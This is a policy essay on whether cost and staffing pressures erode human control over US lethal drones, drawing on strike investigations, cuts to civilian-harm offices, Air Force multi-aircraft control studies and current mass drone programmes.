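On 3 October 2015 an AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz and killed 42 people. Central Command's investigation, released in April 2016, concluded that the crew had mistaken the hospital for a nearby building held by the Taliban. It also found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures ranging from counselling and reprimands to removal from command, but prosecutors charged nobody.

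On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A strike team had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours, believing he was preparing an attack. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias, poor communication and mistakes in carrying out the strike, but found no violation of law. That December the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish no one.

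In both the Kunduz and Kabul strikes, the attackers killed civilians while sincerely believing they had a proper target. People were disciplined over Kunduz because they had broken rules, but not over Kabul, where the investigator concluded that nobody had. This is a reasonable way to treat individuals, since people who follow their training in good faith can still be wrong. But it often fails to deter nominal control, which usually follows the rules. An operator with twenty drones who gives each request 63 seconds, as the staffing plan assumes, has broken no rule, and neither has the official who wrote the plan.

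The Kabul strike also complicates the idea that operators mainly need more time. The team had hours, but it had nobody whose job was to doubt the story it had settled on. A deterrent could not have supplied that person, but the action plan could. Nine earlier studies shaped the plan, and its fifth objective was to reduce misidentified targets and the biases behind them, partly through red teams. In effect, the Pentagon responded to Kabul by changing the system and not punishing individuals, as many accident investigators would recommend. In 2025 the Army stopped paying for its red team instructors, so the department was giving up one of the procedures meant to correct the failures it had blamed instead of individuals.

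Two strikes are too few to show whether punishment deters. The discipline after Kunduz did not prevent the Kabul strike six years later, but different people carried out that strike under different conditions, and nobody can count the strikes that officers called off because they feared punishment.

### Commanders' duties without advisers

The Center and its staff were advisers, and dismissing them does not change a commander's legal duties. Armies fought under the same laws of war long before 2022. Central Command issued its own policies on civilian casualties in 2016 and 2018, and it still had intelligence officers and lawyers after the cuts. The Cove bases a commander's accountability on Articles 86 and 87 of the 1977 Protocol, which it treats as binding custom. Neither article mentions a civilian harm team. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent and report breaches by people under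 their control. Article 86 makes them responsible if they knew of a breach, or had information from which they should have concluded that one was happening or about to happen, and failed to act against it.

This is right as a statement of law. A commander with one adviser owes civilians the same care as a commander with 16, and can meet that duty by approving fewer strikes, just as a commander short of operators can launch fewer drones.

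Yet the duty in Article 86 depends on what the commander knew or had the information to conclude. Advisers who map schools and count the dead provide that information. Without them, more mistakes look like honest ones, and it becomes harder to prove that anybody should have known better. So the cuts leave the duty in place but weaken the evidence needed to enforce it. The commanders' answers to Hegseth's poll suggest that officers wanted this information and would not welcome its loss.

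In 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general found Central Command's records of civilian casualty cases so incomplete that the command could not show its forces had followed policy. The 2022 programme was meant to fix this, partly through the database that the Army later abandoned.

### Money or policy

Money probably did not drive these cuts, so they do not directly support the argument from cost. Officials told Defense One that civilian harm work cost about $80 million a year across all the commands, including $7 million for the Center. The Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, about 19,000 times as much.

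The reasons officials gave also point to policy. Current and former officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the focus on civilians "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". He later promised a gathering of generals that he would end "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". Colby wrote that the Center should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The Army's claim of redundancy is closer to an argument about efficiency. The Joint Staff attributed the end of the Army's red team training to a lack of funds, but that lack resulted from a decision not to provide them.

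A wider drive to shrink the workforce made the cuts easier. According to Defense One (2026), the Pentagon lost about 110,000 civilian employees within a year of Hegseth's taking office and hired some 30,000, a net loss of just over 10 per cent. MOAA's *Pentagon Failed to Assess Impact of Cuts to Civilian Workforce, Watchdog Finds* quotes Hegseth describing the purpose as making government more efficient. It also summarises a May 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that the Pentagon had not properly assessed the effects of the cuts, although the law restricts reductions in the civilian workforce. At least three of the 28 bodies facing cuts in the fiscal 2026 budget had failed to give Congress the explanation it required. But civilian harm staff fell by nearly 90 per cent, so the general cut of 10 per cent explains little of their loss.

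These cuts are therefore weak evidence that budgets hollow out human control, but better evidence of how strong the floors are. A budget office that wanted to save on supervision could likewise keep the rule and the office but leave the posts empty. It might meet the same opposition, and a budget official would probably find it harder than a determined defense secretary to overrule nearly every senior commander. Supporters could defend the posts better if they could show what the posts achieve. In March 2024 the GAO recommended that the Pentagon set performance measures for the action plan, but the department declined. When Hegseth asked a year later what the programme was worth, commanders could offer their experience but no figures.

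Those commanders may regain part of the programme. In April 2026, after the deaths in Yemen and Minab, Colby proposed to Hegseth that it have 70 full-time staff, or 35 per cent of its original strength. Nine commanders had chosen that level in early 2025 as the least bad option offered to them. The proposal would also create new teams at the regional commands and move the Center from the Army to the Joint Staff.

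## The US Air Force's attempt to have one pilot fly several drones

The Air Force's armed drones are a closer test of the argument from cost than the civilian harm programme is. The Air Force was short of drone pilots for years, and from 2006 it had a control station designed to let one pilot fly four aircraft at once, a practice it called multi-aircraft control. If a shortage of people pushes armed forces to put more weapons under each operator, we would expect that to have happened here.

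### The people behind one patrol

The main aircraft were the Predator, which could carry two Hellfire missiles, and its larger successor, the Reaper. The Air Force officially retired the Predator in 2018, according to The War Zone's *Is The U.S. Flying MQ-1 Predator Drones Again?*, and still flies the Reaper. The U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance* reports that General William Fraser, then vice chief of staff, said such systems were unmanned in name only when the Air Force launched its long-term plan for drones in 2009.

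The Air Force measures its drone operations in patrols. One patrol keeps a drone over an area day and night, which typically takes four aircraft, according to DVIDS, the military's news service. Three people work on the mission at any moment. The pilot, an officer, flies the aircraft and commands the mission. An enlisted sensor operator aims the camera, and a mission intelligence coordinator handles messages between the crew and everyone else with an interest in the flight.

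Those three need relief crews. The Air Force's intelligence chief, Deptula (2009), allowed for ten pilots per patrol in his briefing *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047*. The Government Accountability Office reported in April 2014 that the service considered ten crews per patrol the best number and 8.5 the minimum, and that it had been operating with fewer than ten. Ten pilots who share one seat around the clock each spend about 17 hours a week at the controls. The rest of their time goes to briefings, training, leave and other duties.

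Pilots are a small part of a drone patrol's staff. Air Combat Command's *RQ-1/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (Retired)* lists about 55 people for round-the-clock deployed operations with a set of four Predators. The Los Angeles Times reported in December 2011 that the Air Force needed at least 168 people to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours, including intelligence analysts and others at home. If ten of the 168 were pilots, halving their number would have cut the patrol's staff by only 3 per cent, though the two figures may have been counted differently.

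The Air Force wanted to use fewer pilots because it could not train them fast enough. Predator and Reaper patrols rose from 5 in 2004 to 38 in 2009, according to Deptula's briefing. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) put the shortage at about 100 pilots and called for more than 1,100 crews within three to five years.

### One pilot and four Predators

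In September 2005 a test unit flew two Predators from a single station over southern Nevada, and two days later it flew four, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. The system entered service the following March. In combat, according to Dumboski (2006) in *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*, the pilot was to attack a target with one Predator while the other three stayed near stationary targets. Each aircraft kept its own sensor operator, so the design needed fewer pilots but just as many people watching the ground.

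Pilots learned the system on real missions over Iraq. By July 2006 they had worked up to flying three aircraft at once, and their squadron expected them to reach four by the following January. The squadron's director of operations said the system allowed more flights per pilot and per control station, both of which were in short supply.

It is hard to tell how widely crews used the system after that. The flight plan mentions "thousands of combat hours" of multi-aircraft control, but in the same paragraph it says that operations at the time restricted each operator to one aircraft. In the same month, May 2009, the Air Force chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, said that the service had one crew fly one Predator from one station. SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants”* (2009) quotes him calling this "a very Neanderthal way of operating".

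These statements are consistent if multi-aircraft control was used, but rarely. The 38 patrols of 2009 provided 912 hours of coverage a day, so 5,000 hours of multi-aircraft control, for example, would equal less than six days of the fleet's coverage.

### The savings projected in 2009

Deptula's July 2009 briefing set out how many fewer pilots the Air Force hoped to need. With the existing system, 50 patrols would need 500 pilots, plus 70 to fly aircraft to and from the patrol areas. With multi-aircraft control, scheduled for 2012, the same patrols would need 250 pilots and no extra pilots for transit, a saving of 56 per cent. In a later, undated stage, software would run half the patrols and the total would fall to 150 pilots. The slide gives that saving as 64 per cent, but a fall from 570 to 150 is 74 per cent.

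According to a note on the slide, one pilot can fly up to four aircraft, but the Air Force based its 2012 figures on a lighter load. Each station would handle two patrols and one aircraft in transit, with the remaining capacity held back for a surge. So even when promoting the idea, the Air Force planned for each pilot to have only two drones over targets. The transit flights, where nobody has to judge a target, accounted for 70 of the 320 pilots saved.

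The flight plan was cautious too. It proposed one pilot and four sensor operators for up to four aircraft in "benign operations", meaning quiet surveillance. For transit, it projected a reduction of up to 40 per cent in the number of operators. Deptula's briefing illustrated the potential of automation by comparing a conventional harbour, with four operators for each crane, to an automated one, with one operator for six cranes. But a crane operator knows in advance that every container is meant to be moved, while a Predator pilot may start a shift watching an empty house and later have to decide whether to fire at somebody leaving it.

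### When one drone has to strike

In *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, McGrogan and Schneider (2011), two students at the Air Force's graduate school, built a computer model of a Predator pilot's work. The model scores each task by the demands it makes on the pilot's eyes, ears, speech, thought and hands, and adds a penalty when tasks overlap. After talking to serving Predator pilots, they set 60 as the score above which performance might suffer over long periods.

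The penalty for overlapping tasks made up 60 per cent of the workload when two tasks coincided and 75 per cent when three did. A pilot's workload therefore grows faster than the number of drones, so dividing the pilot's time by that number gives too optimistic an estimate.

The table shows the results and the number of pilots each ratio would save. The pilot numbers come from a separate simulation by McGrogan and Schneider, which assumed that pilots could cope with any number of aircraft.

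| Aircraft per pilot | Fewer pilots needed | If every mission stays quiet | If one mission turns urgent for 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | Low workload | The highest workable ratio, with some overload |
| 3 | 60% | Feasible | Significant risk to the mission |
| 4 | 67% | Overloaded 21.5% of the time | Overloaded 29.3% of the time |

Giving each pilot a third and fourth aircraft saves fewer pilots than giving them a second, and it causes most of the overload. The simulated pilot had more work flying four aircraft on quiet missions than one on an urgent mission.

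The pilots told McGrogan and Schneider that most urgent missions begin as quiet ones, so a scheduler cannot simply reserve multi-aircraft control for quiet missions. If each drone were on an urgent mission 10 per cent of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others, a pilot with four drones would have at least one urgent mission 34 per cent of the time and two or more 5 per cent of the time.

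In theory, a reserve of pilots solves this. With 40 drones, an average of four would be urgent at any moment, and each of those would need its own pilot. Nine pilots could fly the other 36, four each, so 13 pilots would be on duty instead of 40. Even with a few more for busy periods, the Air Force would need well under half as many pilots on duty. A prototype control station had a second pilot's seat for this purpose.

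The difficulty is in handing over the other three aircraft when one mission becomes urgent. A pilot taking over a Predator normally gets a briefing of about nine minutes, so properly briefing a colleague on all three would take 27 minutes, nearly the whole of the 30-minute event in the model. McGrogan and Schneider expected the reserve pilot to take over with little or no briefing. That pilot could keep the aircraft flying safely but would not know the details of the mission or which friendly units were involved. If one of those three drones then found a target, the person with authority over its missiles would be the least informed member of the crew.

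The prototype also moved work to the sensor operators, who could steer a drone within an altitude and area that the pilot set. This suits uneventful surveillance, but sensor operators lack a pilot's training, and with more drones per pilot, each pilot has to keep track of several operators.

These results are not conclusive. McGrogan and Schneider could check their model only against pilots flying one aircraft, and it assumed that pilots start every task immediately, when a real pilot would put some off. The thesis was also not official policy. Some of the obstacles looked fixable too. For example, pilots had to check a drone's altitude in five different places during a handover, and better software could make that unnecessary. A year later Machuca (2012), in *Streamlining the Change-Over Protocol for the RPA Mission Intelligence Coordinator*, redesigned the handover between intelligence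 coordinators and estimated that the new version could take as little as a third of the time.

### The Uruzgan strike

One pilot for each aircraft does not guarantee good judgment, as an attack in Afghanistan had shown the year before McGrogan and Schneider finished their thesis. On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada was watching three vehicles in Uruzgan province while US special forces and Afghan troops operated in the area. The crew was fully staffed and had only one aircraft to fly, and analysts in Florida were watching the same video. After more than three hours, US Army helicopters attacked the vehicles and killed as many as 23 people, all of them civilians.

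The analysts had reported possible children. The crew doubted it, and in the exchanges with the troops on the ground the children came to be described as adolescents. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the military's investigation, blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" by the Predator crew for depriving the ground commander of vital information. He found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed command posts for failing to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat.

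The Air Force had about as many people watching this target, for about as long, as it could manage. The crew still decided early on that the convoy was hostile, as the team behind the 2021 Kabul strike did about the aid worker's car. More staff would not have helped unless they could make the crew reconsider. The Florida analysts saw the most important fact in the video, but they reported it to people who could explain it away.

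The number of people involved may even have contributed to the error, because every analyst who helps to check a target also adds messages that somebody has to read. In January 2011 The New York Times reported that Air Force and Army officials now saw information overload as an underlying cause. The crew had been following the video while taking part in dozens of typed and spoken exchanges. In McGrogan and Schneider's simulation of a mission with four aircraft, removing all communication cut the peak workload by 622 points, about ten times the level they regarded as a pilot's limit.

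The analysts at Uruzgan were necessary, because without them perhaps nobody would have mentioned children at all. A pilot flying four Predators, and so watching three other places, would have had even less attention for a doubtful report. Having enough people and time made it possible to see that the convoy was civilian, but someone still had to take the report seriously and pass it on unchanged.

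### Why pilots kept to one aircraft

The Air Force does not seem to have published any order ending multi-aircraft control. It missed its 2012 target date, and in March of that year Machuca still described the practice as a concept under study, held back by overload and communications problems. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), which replaced the 2009 plan, made the use of multi-aircraft control "mission and environment dependent". It also said, nine years after the first test, that one crew would need a new workstation just to manage several aircraft in transit.

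This did not result from any legal limit on the number of drones per pilot. Directive 3000.09 appeared only in November 2012 and sets no such limit. The 2009 flight plan raised legal and ethical questions about machines that make lethal decisions, but not about one pilot flying several drones.

Doctrine was at most a secondary obstacle. McGrogan and Schneider found no formal concept for multi-aircraft operations. The flight plan also raised concerns about drone units whose crews and stations served more than one region, because US military doctrine normally assigns a unit to one commander. If a pilot's drones were working for two commanders and both needed a strike, somebody would have to decide who came first. But the Air Force could have written rules for this, and would have had a strong reason to do so if the rest of the system had worked.

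Fear of crashes does not seem to have been decisive either. McGrogan and Schneider thought that even an unbriefed reserve pilot could keep the aircraft from being lost. They were more worried that drones would arrive late, miss something important or fail during an urgent mission.

That leaves workload, in a control system with little automation, as the best-supported explanation. Testers in 2005 were impressed with the new station, but the pilots McGrogan and Schneider consulted described communications on urgent missions as overwhelming even with one aircraft. Those conversations also helped set the model's limit of 60, so the model does not independently confirm what the pilots said.

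Commanders' demands made the workload harder to avoid. Commanders valued the Predator because one aircraft could find a target, follow it, strike it and check the result. A drone that could only watch while its pilot was busy with another aircraft would have been less useful to them. They therefore had their own reason to want a pilot's full attention, apart from any rule about human control.

The ratio of drones to pilots stayed low even when staffing was at its worst. Byrnes surveyed 114 drone pilots and sensor operators and described the pressure on crews as having reached crisis levels. During the pilot shortage of 2014–2017, the Air Force cut its daily patrols from 65 to 60 and offered large bonuses, but it did not make multi-aircraft control the norm. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of operators must reduce supervision.

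However, the Air Force's attempt was a weak test of the argument from cost, which applies most strongly to cheap aircraft. A set of four Predators with a ground station and satellite link cost $20 million in 2009 prices, and pilots were a small share of the people needed to operate and support each aircraft. The limit on aircraft per pilot was also practical, so better software could remove it without any change in the rules. In 2011, a planner could object that assigning three aircraft to each pilot would damage missions. If a later system could complete those missions at that ratio, the objection would no longer apply, whether or not the pilot had time to judge each target.

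### Three Reapers and one crew

The Air Force's special operations command is now trying to build a system that lets one pilot fly several drones. On 6 December 2023, one pilot and one sensor operator in New Mexico flew three Reapers for about 30 minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Aviationist's *U.S. AFSOC Demonstrates Simultaneous Control Of Three MQ-9A RPAs* (2024) reports that the command's chief called the wider programme its top acquisition priority and promised more demonstrations over the next few years.

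The 2023 demonstration used fewer crew per aircraft than the 2006 Predator station. In 2006, one pilot and four sensor operators handled four aircraft, or 1.25 people per aircraft, with one person watching each camera. The demonstration had one pilot and one sensor operator for three Reapers, or 0.67 people per aircraft, so a single operator had to handle all three cameras. If all three Reapers found possible targets at once, two cameras would have to wait or depend on software. A half-hour flight near a home base is little evidence of how well a crew would manage that.

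Six days later the same unit launched two small drones from a Reaper and added a crew member to control them. So even the Air Force's demonstrations do not always have the same number of people controlling more drones.

Other automation reduces the number of people needed without changing how the decision to fire is made. Traditionally, a local crew launches and lands a Reaper, and a distant crew flies the mission. The 2009 flight plan called for automatic take-off and landing, which the Reaper has since gained. Muir's *Exercise Reaper Castillo pathfinds MQ-9 capabilities in austere environments* reports that in an exercise in late 2024, a pilot and sensor operator in Florida controlled a Reaper as it prepared to land on a dirt strip in New Mexico, more than 1,100 miles away. A force could use the people this frees to keep a full crew on each target, or it could cut their positions to save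 money.

That exercise still used one crew for one aircraft, which Cannon Air Force Base's *Understanding AFSOC's Adaptive Airborne Enterprise* calls the status quo for the Reaper. The same article says the goal is for one crew, or even a single operator, to control several aircraft, and to move from skies the United States controls to contested ones. No public account up to late 2026 seems to describe one crew flying three armed Reapers on a combat patrol. If such patrols begin, a useful early sign of the quality of control will be whether the Air Force again assigns each camera its own sensor operator when a quiet mission turns into a possible strike.

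## US plans for drones in large numbers

The Air Force kept one crew to each aircraft when it was running a few dozen patrols. The Pentagon now plans to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones, and it will not recruit that many people to fly them. For most of the attack drones ordered so far, this doesn't mean that each operator must supervise many more weapons, because that depends on how many drones are in the air at once.

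### Replicator and its successors

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, set an early target of this kind when she announced the Replicator initiative on 28 August 2023. She promised to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) lists some of the choices the Pentagon confirmed, including the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that circles until it has a target and then dives into it. Seven companies were to provide software for autonomy and command.

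When the deadline came in August 2025, officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the military had received hundreds of systems. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Pentagon keeps the exact number secret, and that supporters claim Replicator achieved its larger aim of changing how the Pentagon buys weapons. In *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, Maher (2025) quotes the programme's former director as saying the goal was on track when he left a few months earlier.

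*Move Fast and Scale*, an insider history by Hicks and Sherman, describes how the planners arrived at "multiple thousands". After settling on a military need, Hicks's team checked whether industry could build enough systems, where the money would come from, who would oversee the work and how to announce it. The checks described don't include how many operators the systems would need. The account is abridged, so someone may have counted operators elsewhere. But a month after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service still listed the number of people needed to run thousands of systems as an open issue for Congress.

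The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, created in 2025, absorbed Replicator (Breaking Defense, 2026). In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). By November that office had sent Central Command more than 25,000 systems in a year, at a cost of about $782 million.

Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that more than 24,000 of the systems in that total are defences against enemy drones. Only about 1,300 are attack drones, and just over 100 are boats and underwater vessels, so the total does not mean that Replicator's promise has been kept several times over. A mistake by a counter-drone system will usually destroy a machine, although air defences can also hit aircraft with people in them, as Patriot did.

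### Buying by the hundred thousand

Most of the large numbers come from a separate programme, Drone Dominance, which buys cheap drones that fly into their targets and explode. Companies compete in trials called Gauntlets, where service members fly the drones, and the winners receive orders. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes the first plan, which was to buy about 340,000 drones in two years for $1 billion.

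The target has since shrunk to more than 200,000 drones. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, gives the date as 2027, while Owen West, then a Pentagon adviser on the programme, gave it as January 2028 in testimony prepared for the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones after the first Gauntlet and plans to buy about 60,000 from the winners of the second, which it announced in September 2026. Deliveries lag behind orders. Component shortages had slowed the first batch by August, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. A preliminary schedule reported by DefenseScoop puts the last and largest purchase, 150,000 drones for $345 million ($2,300 each), between August 2027 and January 2028.

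For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, compared with $225.9 million the year before, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the total request for drones and counter-drone technology at $75 billion.

The group's budget would grow more than 240-fold, but the number of drones may grow much less. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together all unmanned efforts, including operations, training and sustainment, so part of the increase may be money that other offices used to hold. Although the request covers training, a budget total cannot show how many vehicles each trained person will supervise.

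### Dividing drones by operators

S2MARTS's *Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the Pentagon's call for bids for the second phase of Drone Dominance, projects orders for 60,000 drones. Half are for strikes at up to about 20 kilometres and half for fighting in and around buildings, trenches and tunnels. Makers must supply one set of reusable control equipment for every 20 drones, or 3,000 sets in all. If one person works each set, the ratio of operators to drones appears to be roughly 1:20.

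Dividing by trained people gives a higher figure. Each maker must support six training sessions of about 20 students. With the ten orders the Pentagon projected, that makes 10 × 6 × 20 = 1,200 students, or 50 drones each. (The students can presumably teach others, since the makers must also supply manuals and videos, and 1,200 people could not work 3,000 control sets at once.)

Both figures mislead, because they compare operators with a stock of drones that each fly once. A soldier issued with 200 rounds does not fire them all together. For human control, what matters is how many drones are in the air at the same time. On average that is

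drones in the air = launches per hour × hours each drone flies

If a war used up all 60,000 drones in 90 days and each flew for half an hour (the 90 days and the half hour are invented figures), units would launch about 28 an hour and have 14 in the air on average. Even if they launched each day's drones within the same hour, about 330 would be in the air at once, or fewer than one for every three of the 1,200 students.

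The US might run out of drones before it runs out of operators. If each student flew four drones a day, one after another, they would use up the whole order of 60,000 in less than two weeks. Makers need to supply a fuze and payload for only 60 per cent of the drones, and a quarter of those payloads are for training, so as few as 27,000 would arrive ready for lethal use.

Wages give planners little reason to raise the ratio in such a war. A long-range drone costs $4,500 and its munition $3,250, so an operator who launches four a day uses up $31,000 of equipment daily. If the operator costs $150,000 a year (also invented), five days of launches cost more than employing the operator for a year. In peacetime the operator costs more, because the drones sit in a warehouse while the operator still draws a salary. Budget pressure on operators is therefore likely to be strongest between wars, and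 units would have to start the next war with however many operators were left.

### Swarms, boats and drone wingmen

The ratio does rise when one person controls several drones at the same time. The call for bids for the second phase of Drone Dominance lists this ability among several features that the government thinks may indicate an effective system. The feature is optional, and the stated benefits are more simultaneous strikes and less mental load on the operator, not lower staffing costs. The same 60,000 drones could thus mean a ratio of 1:1 or 1:4, depending on which controllers units receive and how they use them.

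The Pentagon tried the 1:4 version on 8 January 2026 in an experiment called Swarm Forge. One drone led three others, which struck three simulated tanks within seconds of one another. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) gives two accounts of who chose the targets. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, which supplied the software, said a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

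If the operator selected the tanks, one person decided on all three targets before the attack began, and the swarm could count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. If the leader drone selected them, the operator was at most a supervisor with a few seconds to object.

Boats raise the ratio for a different reason, their long patrols. A boat on a 30-day patrol needs 720 hours of supervision, the same as 1,440 half-hour drone flights. A hundred such patrols would need as many hours as 144,000 flights, more than twice the number of drones in the second Drone Dominance order. If five people share each seat around the clock, giving each of a hundred boats its own operator takes 500 people. A navy with only 50 could keep ten on duty, each supervising ten boats.

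One operator may well manage ten boats crossing an empty sea, but the job gets harder when several of them meet other vessels at once or when the boats are armed. In a prize contest, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, asks for boats that each carry at least two aerial drones, one of them armed. It also asks that operators be able to keep "positive control" of both the boat and its aircraft throughout a mission. If officials apply that standard literally, a person with ten boats would have to control at least thirty vehicles.

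Whether sharing operators saves much also depends on the price of the boat. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $50 million for one medium-sized uncrewed vessel. Five operators at $150,000 each would cost $750,000 a year, so sharing them among ten such vessels would save little compared with the purchase price. The cost argument is stronger for small boats that a navy can buy in large numbers.

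Drone wingmen, which the Air Force calls collaborative combat aircraft, are uncrewed jets that fly with a crewed fighter and take directions from its pilot. They raise the ratio of aircraft to pilots by design. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, gave a planning figure of 1,000, which assumed two for each of 500 fighters. Two was also the limit for urgent missions in the 2011 model of Predator workload, but that pilot had nothing else to fly. Wingmen should need far less steering than a Predator did, but a pilot in a dogfight has very little attention to spare for judging a wingman's target.

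It is harder to judge how much the number of operators matters for long-range attack drones. Central Command announced its first squadron of them in December 2025, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). They may fly for hours, so a salvo puts many in the air at once. The number of operators during the flight matters a lot if the drones can search for targets on arrival, but little if they fly to fixed coordinates, because the important judgment then comes before launch.

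| Programme | Vehicles | Effect on vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance, first two phases | About 30,000 single-use drones ordered, about 60,000 more planned | None if units fly them one at a time |
| Drone Dominance, added phase for "bombers" | Reusable drones that drop munitions and return | None if flown one at a time, though each one can fly again |
| Long-range attack drones for Central Command | More than 1,300 | Depends on whether they choose or change targets in flight |
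| Boats and underwater vessels for Central Command | More than 100 | Rises unless each has its own operators in shifts |
| Drone wingmen | Two per fighter in the 2023 planning figure | Rises by design |
| Swarm Forge | Four drones in one experiment | One operator to four drones |

NSTXL's *Drone Dominance* describes reusable bombers, which weaken the comparison with ammunition. A unit that receives new bombers faster than it loses them will build up a fleet, and it will eventually face questions about why most of that fleet is on the ground.

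### Software that directs whole groups

Official interest in higher ratios of drones to operators is easiest to see in software. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", a program that turns a spoken or typed order into detailed instructions for a group of air, ground or sea vehicles. According to Breaking Defense, the aim is to move beyond needing at least one trained operator for each drone. Defense One described the contest as a sign that the military was looking beyond buying robots in bulk to the problem of commanding them.

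The orchestrator is meant to let a service member without special training direct many vehicles. That could help human control as well as harm it. If anyone in a platoon can direct a drone, the shortage of operators largely disappears, and a commander could assign ten soldiers to ten drones. But, like the Patriot crews of 2003, those soldiers would know little about how the software picks targets or where it tends to fail. The software also makes it possible for one person to direct a large group of drones, and someone else has to decide how many each person directs.

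The contest's organisers recognised some of the danger. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group, calls the human "the ethical decision maker" and says this person must always understand what the system is doing and why. The guidance for companies also requires displays to show accurately which vehicles are in contact, to prevent "false assumptions of control". An operator who can see that 15 of 20 drones are out of contact is better off than one who believes all 20 can receive orders, but the display gives the operator no way to stop those 15.

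### A new command and new careers

If the services trained enough operators, they could buy drones on this scale, even boats, without assigning more of them to each operator. The organisation that will influence this most is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 and which is not yet fully established. A four-star officer will lead it. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will have "service-like authorities" and will combine buying with operations. Senators had already proposed a robot warfare command in their version of the annual defence bill, according to Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. Each service will add its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

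Hegseth also announced new job specialties for robotics in every military department, saying that "a new generation of autonomous warfighters" needed career paths. The Army already has robotics technicians. Tucker (2026) reports in *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation* that the Special Forces' training chief thinks battlefield autonomy requires more than drone pilots and mechanics.

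A career field can protect human supervision of weapons, because people who stay in a job for years learn how the machines fail. It also gives planners a headcount to compare with the number of vehicles. But creating a career field doesn't guarantee a given number of posts, or that the people in them will supervise weapons rather than repair them.

A memo of 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), sets a short timetable for the command, with initial capability due by 1 October 2027. It gave the command's planning team, led by West, until 4 December to direct the services on robotics career fields, and until 7 January to nominate a commander. The command's approved mission is to provide "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend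 more on defence than the attack costs. The wording quoted from the memo mentions cost but not human supervision. This is only weak evidence of the command's priorities, because a one-sentence mission leaves out a great deal.

### Limits on the ratio and tests of it

No programme described here seems to publish a maximum number of vehicles per operator. The second Drone Dominance call for bids sets exact figures for other requirements. Makers must provide spares for 5 per cent of common parts, night vision for a fifth of the drones and a warhead of at least two kilograms for long-range strikes. The 1:20 figure for control sets determines how much equipment a maker ships, but does not stop a soldier from flying several drones at once.

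The Gauntlets do measure something related, since the criteria for the second included operators' mental load, alongside speed of deployment, pace of attacks and strike accuracy. Makers had about three days to train the military teams, who then had to find and attack targets under jamming, without the makers' help. Harper reports 1,858 flights on 23 types of drone from 19 companies. That is far more flying than most laboratory studies include, and service members did it under some pressure.

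The Pentagon publishes the rankings but not the scoring method, so outsiders cannot tell how much mental load counted. A system that let one person attack four targets at once might lose points for overloading the operator but gain more for the pace of its attacks. The published criteria also do not mention how often operators refused to strike people they should not strike. Organisers could measure this cheaply in trials on this scale by mixing civilians in among the targets and varying the number of drones per person.

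### Spending and review

At a Senate hearing on the fiscal 2027 budget, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that the Pentagon's policy must grow along with its spending, adding that "this is where we probably lag behind". She argued that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 was not designed for. According to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating". But his reasons included adversaries' capabilities and lessons from the war with Iran, so the update he has in mind might loosen the rules as easily as tighten them.

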